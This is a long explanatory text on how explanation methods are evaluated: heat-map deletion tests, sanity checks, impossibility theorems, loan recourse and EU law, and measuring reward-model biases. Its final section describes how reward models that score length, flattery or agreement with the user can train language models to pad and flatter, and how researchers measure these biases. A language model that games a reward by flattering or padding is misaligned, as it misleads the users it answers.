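| x1 | 50% | 90% |
| x2 | 100% | 100% |

Without x1, the original model performs at chance. A retrained model learns to use x2, which matches the label 90% of the time. The middle column shows what the original model uses, while the last column shows what information remains in the data. If x1 and x2 always agreed, the retrained model would score 100% in every row, and ROAR could not distinguish a map that highlights x1 from one that highlights x2.

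The same confusion affects an artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to argue for retraining. Their data have 16 features, which all share a source of noise, but only four carry information about the label. The original model's accuracy falls quickly as the other twelve are deleted, but a retrained model's does not, so they conclude that deletion without retraining is misleading. However, the twelve features are useful to the original model because it can use them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. If it does, the deletion test correctly identifies the features the model uses, and ROAR those that carry information about the label.

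A hospital that plans to use a particular classifier needs to know whether that classifier relies on the markers. ROAR retrains the model, so it is more useful to developers who want to know whether removing the markers from the training images would leave enough information to detect the disease. Even then, high accuracy after retraining may come from another shortcut, such as the image edges.

ROAR scores can also mislead when the aim is only to rank explanation methods. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show this with a mathematical argument and experiments in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they updated for a workshop in 2026. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that blurring a finished heat map cannot add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another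 filter that makes maps coarser improved it in 74.

The shape of the deleted area is part of the reason. Song and colleagues deleted half of each photograph in a set of bird images, without using a model to choose the pixels. Retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can work around scattered gaps more easily than one large hole. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-performing methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others spread their deletions more widely. The shape of the maps may therefore explain some of those two methods' lead.

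### Choosing what replaces the pixels

Any deletion test needs a value to replace the deleted pixels, and no value is neutral for every image. On a chest X-ray, for example, air appears black, so blacking out part of a lung may suggest a different disease.

ROAD (remove and debias) instead fills each gap with values that fit the surrounding pixels. It needs no retraining, which cuts computation by 99%, according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023). However, ROAD still tends to give coarse maps better scores. In experiments by Song and colleagues, blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

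The marker swap avoids much of the difficulty. The replacement is a real marker from another X-ray, and the pasted random patches leave similar seams. If the seams alone caused the swap's effect, the random patches should have had an equally large effect.

Developers can also prepare a model for deletion tests by hiding parts of its inputs during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this with a language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They call an explanation faithful if its scores predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance (agreement) and the interventions produce only inputs or internal states of a kind that the training covered (validity). Hiding a word is therefore a valid intervention on a model that was trained on text with hidden words.

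The same idea should work for images, but it doesn't help with a finished classifier that was never trained on masked images. The developers could train it further on such images, but the hospital would then have to evaluate the new version instead of the old one.

### Scrambling the weights

A heat map may have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, show that some maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no model. They propose a randomisation check:

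1. Compute the map for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In another version of the check, researchers shuffle the training labels and train a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess the labels of new images. If its maps match those of the properly trained network, the maps cannot be showing how the images relate to the correct labels.

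Plain gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative contributions as it works backwards from the output, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure of similarity. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several layers had been randomised, probably because the method multiplies its scores by pixel values. The sizes of the scores stayed correlated with the originals, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

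The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained each network to recognise only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed on this task.

Passing the randomisation check supports only the claim that the maps depend on the model's weights. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, because different weights would give a different pattern. Researchers still read too much into the check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

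In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) add a check for models whose output stays the same when the whole image shifts. The map should shift with the image. In one of their examples, a classifier gives a picture of a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after the shift, but the map changes instead of shifting with the image. An edge detector would also pass this check, since edges move with the image. A hospital can use both kinds of check to reject a mapping method, but it needs other evidence to trust one.

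### Planted shortcuts

It is hard to grade an explanation without knowing what the model uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, solve this by adding a known shortcut to the training images. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, every image of one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

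To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the shortcut's class. They called a network spurious if the prediction changed more than 85% of the time, and normal if it changed less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

They then ran both kinds of network on images with the hospital tag and compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for two unrelated photographs.

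| Method | Hand X-rays: network uses the tag | Hand X-rays: network ignores it | Dogs: network uses the tag | Dogs: network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network uses it, but also when the network doesn't use it. For dogs, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal tag map slightly more when the network didn't use the tag than when it did. A hospital that trusted such a map could reject a sound classifier. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

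A shortcut is harder to find when the user doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the shortcut, and concluded that the methods would not alert the user. The test is demanding because a map can hardly highlight a tag that isn't in the image. DeGrave's team had an easier task because the markers were in the X-rays they examined.

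The researchers also ran an experiment in which 200 people rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. When participants had no warning about shortcuts, they gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds. So the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the classifier.

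Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, so the user has to guess what the shortcut is. In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations of spurious and normal models, and argues that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts after all.

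Adding the tag to images and counting how many of the model's answers change is a causal test, and it is more direct than any of the explanations. Someone who already suspects a particular shortcut can run this test without a heat map. Heat maps are mainly useful for suggesting which shortcuts to test, but the evidence for them is weakest for that use.

More recent work uses tasks where the correct explanation is known. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, use classifiers that compute logical formulas on tables of true and false values. They score each input by its responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing this one flips the output. For "A or B" with both true, changing A flips the output only after B becomes false, so A has a responsibility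 of 1/2.

On formulas where making an input true can make the output false, exact Shapley values identified the right inputs in 15% to 40% of cases, depending on the setting, and saliency scores did so in 23% to 40%. The researchers' own tool did so in 34% to 78%, but they designed it to estimate responsibility, which the other methods don't measure. Even when the model is fully known, the correct explanation depends on the question being asked. An earlier benchmark, for example, counted an input as relevant only if changing it alone would change the output, so it would count A as irrelevant.

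### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some questions about a model, a large family of attribution methods may be no better than guessing. The methods have two properties:

- Completeness: the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline.
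- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both, and so does Expected Gradients, the method in the COVID-19 study.

The question must be about how the output changes when a feature moves within a certain range around its current value. Features must vary continuously, and part of the baseline must lie outside that range. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior inside the range with any simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this last condition.

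Now suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the output responds to this pixel" and "it does not". Let sensitivity and specificity be the user's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours. The theorem is

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 1.

An example with one feature shows why. Take a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. By completeness, the score must equal f(1) − f(0). Consider three models that all output 0 at 0:

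- the first rises steadily to 1;
- the second rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1;
- the third reaches 1 at the halfway point and stays there.

All three models give the feature a score of 1. But if the feature increases slightly from its current value, the first model's output rises, the second's falls and the third's stays the same (assuming each line continues in the same direction). The score depends on what happens far from the current value, so it doesn't show the effect of a small change.

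The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether the scores predicted the effect of small changes to single features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing almost everywhere. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests changed one pixel at a time and a marker covers many, but the theorem also extends to groups of features.

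*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it is unsurprising when a short list of scores fails to describe a complicated function. It proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scoring whole groups of features can succeed where scoring features individually fails.

The theorems leave several possibilities open. Attribution is exact for linear models, and a plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. Above all, the limit applies only to someone who relies on the scores alone. Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and look at the output. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and we want to detect a change of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs at random values give no false alarms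 and detect the change with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for instance, 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features, because the method tries arbitrary combinations of pixel values, and ten watermark pixels can take about 20,000 runs. To answer a narrower question about a marker, a hospital can replace it with one from another clinic and run the classifier once more on each image.

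## Explaining a refused loan

A person refused a loan usually sees one decision and never gets to run the model, whereas a hospital can run its classifier as often as it likes. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too weak. Her complaint reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2025 on what such companies must explain.

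An applicant who asks "Why was I refused, and what would change the answer?" may want to know any of three things:

- which inputs the score depended on;
- which different inputs the model would have approved;
- what the applicant could do that would lead to approval.

Anyone who can run the model can answer the first two, because they are model-level. Advice on what to do also needs a world-level claim, for example about what happens to a person's savings when their pay goes up. (Karimi's six questions do not separate approved inputs from possible actions.)

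Suppose a lender approves an application when income + 0.5 × savings is at least 60, with all amounts in thousands. The applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 20, for a score of 50.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, are a common way to report which inputs a score depended on. If v(S) is the expected score when we know only the features in the set S, the average over all M! orders of the applicant's M features is:

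φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here R is an order and S_R is the set of features that come before feature i.

The formula does not specify how to fill in the features that are still unknown. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the two most popular ways to do this. The marginal version takes every case in the data, overwrites the known features with the applicant's values, and averages the model's outputs. The conditional version averages only over cases that already have those values. Chen and colleagues call the marginal version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data".

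For a linear model, the marginal value of a feature is its weight times its difference from the average, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 24, and so a score of 62. The refused applicant then gets −10 for income and −2 for savings. If everyone's savings equal exactly 0.4 × income + 4, either feature reveals the other, so the conditional version splits the 12 missing points equally and gives each feature −6. An applicant who read those numbers would think savings had counted as much as income, but raising the savings figure to the average would add only 2 points.

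The conditional version can even assign a negative value to a feature that the model never uses. In the first section, it gave the toy classifier's unused input x2 a value of 0.4 when both inputs were +1. If x2 is −1 instead, its value becomes −0.4, while the marginal version still gives it 0. If x2 were an entry in a credit file, a lender using the conditional version would tell the applicant that the entry had counted against them.

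Chen and colleagues compared the two versions of the Shapley value on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by each version. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

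This result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in the model's output from setting that feature to its average, so ranking features by the size of this value must put the largest changes first. The experiment confirms that the conditional ranking would direct applicants to features that matter less to the model. It provides little evidence about which advice is useful, since the features included age, which applicants can't change to the average.

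Chen and colleagues suggest that the conditional version could help detect bias, because it can give credit to a sensitive feature the lender left out if other inputs stand in for it. They add that a simple correlation analysis would also find such stand-ins.

*shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, repeats the objection that the marginal version tests the model on implausible inputs. This does no harm in the linear loan model, but a more flexible model might give an erratic score to someone with a very high income and no savings. But the conditional version needs a distribution that is typically unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out. With 20 features there are about a million sets S, and each needs its own conditional average unless the software samples the sets.

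The marginal version of SHAP is the better choice for listing reasons for refusal, provided the lender checks that the model behaves sensibly at the combinations of input values this version uses. The lender also has to state which version it used, because both are called SHAP.

Neither version shows how to get approved. The values explain the 12-point gap between this applicant and the average applicant, but this applicant needs only 10 more points to pass. The impossibility theorems show that, in more complicated models, the values may not even predict whether a small change to an input would raise or lower the score.

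### Inputs the model would have approved

In 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe how things would have had to be different for the person to get the outcome they wanted. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the usual version as a search problem:

minimise dist(x, x_F) subject to h(x) ≠ h(x_F) and x ∈ P

Here x_F is the applicant's actual file, h is the model's decision, and dist measures how different two files are. P is an optional set of plausible files, which keeps the search away from combinations that rarely occur in the data.

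In the loan example, the model would have approved an income of 50 with the same savings, or savings of 40 with the same income. The nearest approved file depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the changes in thousands, the nearest approved file has 10 more in income and the same savings. If we use straight-line distance, it has 8 more in income and 4 more in savings. Neither measure is wrong, so an explanation should state which one it uses or offer several approved files.

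A counterfactual explanation is easy to test by running the model once on the altered application and checking whether it is approved. It is harder to check that no smaller change would have worked, although some search methods can guarantee how close their answer is to the smallest change that works.

The word "counterfactual" causes confusion here. In Pearl's sense, a counterfactual about a person includes everything that would have followed from the change. The search above changes entries in a file without accounting for their effects on anything else about the person. Bjøru and colleagues therefore call these explanations contrastive, a name that Karimi and colleagues also consider more appropriate.

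### What the applicant could do

Later methods excluded impossible changes, such as becoming younger, from the explanations. But they still treated the differences between the applicant's file and one that would be approved as a list of things to do. Karimi and colleagues object that one change leads to others. Their alternative, causal recourse, takes these consequences into account and searches for the set of actions that would lead to approval with the least effort.

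To predict the consequences, they use a structural causal model of the applicant's circumstances and the three steps for computing a counterfactual (abduction, action and prediction). Suppose this applicant's savings equal 0.4 × income plus an amount u that reflects everything else about them.

1. Abduction: infer u from the file. It is 20 − 0.4 × 40 = 4.
2. Action: set income to 40 + d, and leave the rule for savings in place.
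3. Prediction: compute the new savings, 0.4 × (40 + d) + 4 = 20 + 0.4d, and the new score, 50 + 1.2d.

The score reaches 60 when d is about 8.3. The applicant needs a smaller rise than the counterfactual explanation implied, because part of the extra pay ends up as savings.

| Case | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file as it stands | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Income entry changed by +10, savings entry left alone | 50 | 20 | 60 |
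| Real rise of 8.3 | 48.3 | 23.3 | 60 |
| Real rise of 10 | 50 | 24 | 62 |

Here, someone who followed the counterfactual explanation would still get the loan, but would have done more than necessary. They could be refused again if the better-paid job were in a more expensive city and each extra 1 of income lowered savings by 0.4. A rise of 10 in income would then leave savings of 16 and a score of 58. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to work in general only if the variables the person changes do not affect the other inputs.

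The kind of action also matters. An applicant who gets money from relatives can still save from their pay, so the model should keep its rule for savings and add the gift to the result. A single action can also change several inputs, as when finding a better-paid job affects both income and length of employment. Some inputs can change even though nobody can act on them directly. A credit score, for example, may respond to higher savings, so a method that marks it as fixed will miss some routes to approval.

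Karimi and colleagues tried their method on a German credit dataset with four features: gender, age, credit amount and repayment period. For a 32-year-old man whom the model had rated risky, the standard method recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 to 22 months. This required 42% less effort by the researchers' measure. Across 50 people with bad ratings, the standard recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with a logistic regression model, and 65% more with a decision tree.

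The researchers also prove that, when the causal model is right, the easiest causal recommendation never takes more effort than a standard one that works. This guaranteed the direction of the result, and the experiment shows how much effort can be saved, given their causal model and their measure of effort. They built the causal model by assuming which features affect which and fitting linear regressions, and nobody in the experiment actually waited a year or borrowed less.

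### Objections to causal recourse

Three objections concern what happens after an applicant follows the advice. The LendingClub and German credit experiments address none of them, because both altered records on a computer and left the lending model unchanged.

**The causal model is rarely known.** The figure of 8.3 depends on the applicant saving 40% of any extra pay. If they spend all of it, their score stops at 58.3 and the lender refuses them again. The 40% probably comes from comparing different people, and careful people may both earn more and save more, so a pay rise might not increase savings at all. The method of Karimi and colleagues assumes there are no hidden common causes such as carefulness.

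One reply is to give probabilities, as *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) does. Suppose the share that the applicant would save is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40%. A rise of 9 then has a 44% chance of leading to approval, a rise of 9.5 has a 74% chance, and a rise of 10 is certain to. So the plain counterfactual explanation gives the cautious advice here, provided that savings don't fall. A lender could test its causal model by following customers whose pay has gone up and comparing their savings with the model's predictions.

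Even a correct model of savings leaves out what a particular person is able to do. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) addresses this problem. Two applicants may have identical files, but one can work longer hours and the other has a child to look after. The lender would have to ask them to find this out.

**The score may rise while creditworthiness does not.** Suppose the applicant borrows 20 from relatives the week before applying again. Their savings rise to 40 and the model approves them, but they now owe 20 more and are no more likely to repay. The prediction that the action would lead to approval was correct. But savings used to be a sign of something else, such as steady habits, which borrowed money does not provide.

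A lender can respond by recommending only actions that also make repayment more likely, but this also requires knowing what causes default. Explanation and advice then conflict, because an accurate explanation has to mention that the model counts borrowed money as savings, while good advice would leave that out. It is sensible to keep the explanation and the advice separate, and to treat a large gap between them as a fault in the model. To measure the gap, a lender could compare the repayment rate of people who followed its advice with that of others who have the same scores.

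**Lenders retrain their models.** Suppose so many applicants borrow from relatives that the lender notices, retrains the model, and cuts the weight on savings from 0.5 to 0.3. Our applicant has earned the extra 8.3 and comes back with a score of 55.3, but under the new model they would have needed a rise of 12.5. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) treats this objection together with the previous one. The two are related because once people act on a misleading sign, it loses its predictive value, and retraining will tend to remove it.

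The applicant could aim well above the pass mark, but that takes extra effort to guard against a model change that may never happen. The lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. It would then bear the risk of a change, which is fairer because it controls the model. It can estimate this risk by taking files that an earlier version of its model would have approved and counting how many a later version rejects. This test requires neither a causal model nor new applicants.

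For these reasons, a lender can state with confidence which inputs its model used and which applications the model would have approved. The lender should present any advice about what the applicant should do as a forecast.

### What lenders must explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told the Austrian customer that it gave some of her socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the court in Vienna, the company's information even suggested that her credit was good.

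The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2025 (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22) that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

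The duty therefore covers which inputs the decision depended on. It can also cover which inputs would have been approved, because the Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to explain how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the Court accepts but does not require. The Court also does not require the company to advise people on what to do. It says the right is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, and for that they need an accurate account of the decision more than they need advice.

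The phrase "actually applied" also matters for the choice of Shapley values. Conditional values can attribute a decision to data that the model never used, so a company that relied on them could give a false answer to the question the Court says it must answer.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organisation that uses the AI system, of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, except when the aim is to detect fraud. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR's right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so the new one should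 matter most when an employee makes the decision with the help of a score. The new right again concerns what the decision depended on, and Article 86 does not mention alternative inputs or possible actions.

The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, postponed the main rules for credit scoring and other listed high-risk uses. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives their new starting date as 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

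Two other provisions weaken that reading. The article that classifies systems as high-risk is itself postponed. And the Act applies to systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. An applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 has a stronger case under the GDPR.

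In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may just say "length of residence". These rules cover what the decision depended on, so an applicant may learn that income was the problem without learning how much would have been enough.

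The commentary doesn't prescribe a method of choosing reasons, but it describes two that are acceptable for scoring systems. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. For a score that adds up points for each factor, comparing with all applicants gives the marginal Shapley values, here a shortfall of 10 points for income and 2 for savings. Applicants exactly at the pass mark in the example have an average income of 48.3 and average savings of 23.3, and comparing with them gives shortfalls of 8.3 and 1.7. These add up to the 10 points the applicant was missing, so they are easier to relate to the refusal.

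## Measuring which qualities of a text a reward model rewards

To test how a model responds to savings, a lender can change the savings entry in a loan file and leave everything else as it is. Testing how a model responds to politeness or flattery is harder, because a text has no separate entry for either. Developers face this problem with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if the reward model gives higher scores to long or flattering answers than to helpful ones, the language model learns to pad and flatter.

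### The average effect of a concept

The developer wants to know how the score would change if an answer gained or lost one attribute and otherwise stayed the same. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, turn this into an estimand. (The team includes all three proposers of the 2023 taxonomy of tests.) It is the average treatment effect, the quantity that a drug trial estimates:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

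X is a prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they have the attribute. R is the reward model's score, and E is the average over a set of prompts and answers.

The average can also cover only the answers that already have the attribute (the effect on the treated, or ATT) or only those that lack it (the effect on the untreated, or ATU). A developer who fears that training will lead the model to pad short answers needs the ATU for length, because it measures how much a short answer's score would rise if the answer were longer. The ATT and ATU can differ, for instance if expanding a one-line answer raises its score but trimming a long one doesn't lower its score.

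The counterfactual is needed because answers that have the attribute usually differ in other ways from those that don't, so a difference between the two groups' average scores may not come from the attribute. Suppose sentiment doesn't affect a reward model's scores, but the model takes off 2 points for typos, which appear in 80% of the negative reviews in a dataset and 20% of the positive ones. The negative reviews lose 1.6 points on average and the positive ones 0.4, so positive sentiment seems to be worth 1.2 points.

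### Rewriting a text twice

Nobody can observe both versions of an answer, so Reber and colleagues have a language model (GPT-4o) write the missing one. It also makes changes that nobody asked for, such as correcting typos. Their method, RATE, deals with this by rewriting every text twice:

1. Take an answer that has the attribute, and tell the language model to remove the attribute and change nothing else.
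2. Tell it to put the attribute back into the rewritten answer.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
4. For answers that lack the attribute, add it first and then remove it.
5. Average the differences.

Suppose a text with the attribute scores 2.0, its true counterpart without the attribute would score 1.5, and any rewriting adds 0.3 to the score because it tidies the text.

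| Text | Has the attribute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | 2.0 |
| True counterpart (never observed) | no | 1.5 |
| First rewrite | no | 1.8 |
| Second rewrite | yes | 2.3 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an apparent effect of 0.2, because the tidying offsets most of the loss. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true effect, 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5, because both are tidy.

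Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of answer y that sets the attribute to w. The difference for one answer is then

δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute,

δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not.

The average of the first kind estimates the ATT, and the average of the second kind estimates the ATU. The ATE is the average of these two estimates, weighted by the number of answers of each kind.

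The correction can be large. One answer in the paper, about the history of shooter games, has no capital letters and scores 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scores 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortens that version again, the result still scores 0.147. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.038 with a single rewrite and 0.007 with a double rewrite. Across the eight such answers that Reber and colleagues print, the average estimate falls from 0.019 to 0.002. Eight texts are too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show that much of a single-rewrite result can come from GPT-4o tidying the text.

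### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average, and converges on the true effects as the number of texts grows, under two main assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewrite goes. For example, GPT-4o must be equally likely to fix typos when it makes a review cheerful and when it makes one gloomy. The second is that these changes add to the score independently of the attribute, so that a typo lowers the score by the same amount in a cheerful review as in a gloomy one. The researchers do not claim that these assumptions always hold.

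Suppose rewriting has added 0.4 to a text's score after two passes, more than after one. The second rewrite in the table then scores 2.4, and the estimate rises to 0.6. A text that starts without the attribute scores 1.5, its first rewrite 2.3 and its second 1.9, which gives an estimate of 0.4. The ATT is therefore too high and the ATU too low. These errors cancel in the ATE if the dataset has equally many texts with and without the attribute, but if 80% of the texts have it, the ATE estimate is 0.56.

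An error that depends on the direction of the rewrite is worse. For example, if the language model adds headings whenever it lengthens a text, adding length might bring a bonus of 0.5 and removing it a bonus of 0.3. Both kinds of text would then give an estimate of 0.7, so no choice of dataset would correct the error.

Developers can measure the total effect of the unintended changes by comparing the scores of the original and the second rewrite, which differ by 0.3 in the table. They can also compare the first rewrite with a third, which would lack the attribute too, to see whether further passes keep adding to the score. Neither check would reveal the headings, because neither the first nor the third rewrite would have any. Finding them requires reading the texts or counting the headings.

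### Tests with a known answer

To test whether RATE recovers a true effect, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite without the initial vowel scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite that restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the vowel an effect of −2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. As the researchers added more typos, the plain comparison and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

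Another test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, with data in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. Length should hardly affect such a classifier's scores. As the correlation strengthened, the plain comparison showed a growing effect of length, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the RATE estimate stayed the same.

The true effects aren't known for real reward models, but the choice of method changed the conclusions. The plain comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller effects of sentiment. One of the models had been designed to reduce the length bias of another, and by RATE's estimate the improvement was smaller than it had seemed. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison. That depends on what "longer" means, because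 their instruction to GPT-4o was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which left open whether to add information or padding.

### Comparing the scores with people's preferences

Rewarding length is a fault only if the longer answers are no better. *RATE* does not address whether they are, but Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) do in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used the double rewrite to make pairs of answers that differ in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per attribute. They then compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

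The reward models preferred the answer with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. The preference for lists was less of a problem because people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with the majority of people in only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

For flattery, the average hid disagreements between the reward models and people. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority in 40.6% of individual pairs. The bias of the language models acting as judges was visible in the average, since they chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

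Changing the prompt can also test whether a reward model rewards agreement with the user, without needing a rewriter. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds a suggested answer to the user's question and counts how often each of five reward models switches from preferring the correct answer to preferring the suggested one. On multiple-choice versions of school maths problems, the rate ranged from 25% to 87%. Using a fixed template limits unintended changes, but it tests only the crudest kind of agreement.

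All these tests need someone to name the attribute first. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to propose reasons why one answer outscored another. They test each reason by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's score. For one reward model, 21% of reasons drawn from a fixed list passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's reasons and 48% of the best trained explainer's.

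He and colleagues rewrite each answer only once, but they test both adding and removing a behaviour, which gives some protection against mistaking the effect of rewriting for the effect of the behaviour. If any rewriting adds 0.3 to the score, a behaviour with no effect passes the addition test but fails the removal test. A behaviour that really adds 0.2 also fails the removal test, because the score still rises by 0.1 when it is removed. In most of their results, additions succeeded more often than removals, as one would expect if rewriting tends to raise the score.

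Using their explainer, the researchers also found specific habits that one reward model seemed to favour, such as repeating the user's own details back and adding precise-sounding margins of error. They retrained that model on examples where the worse answer had such a habit. Its score on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from extra training of any kind.

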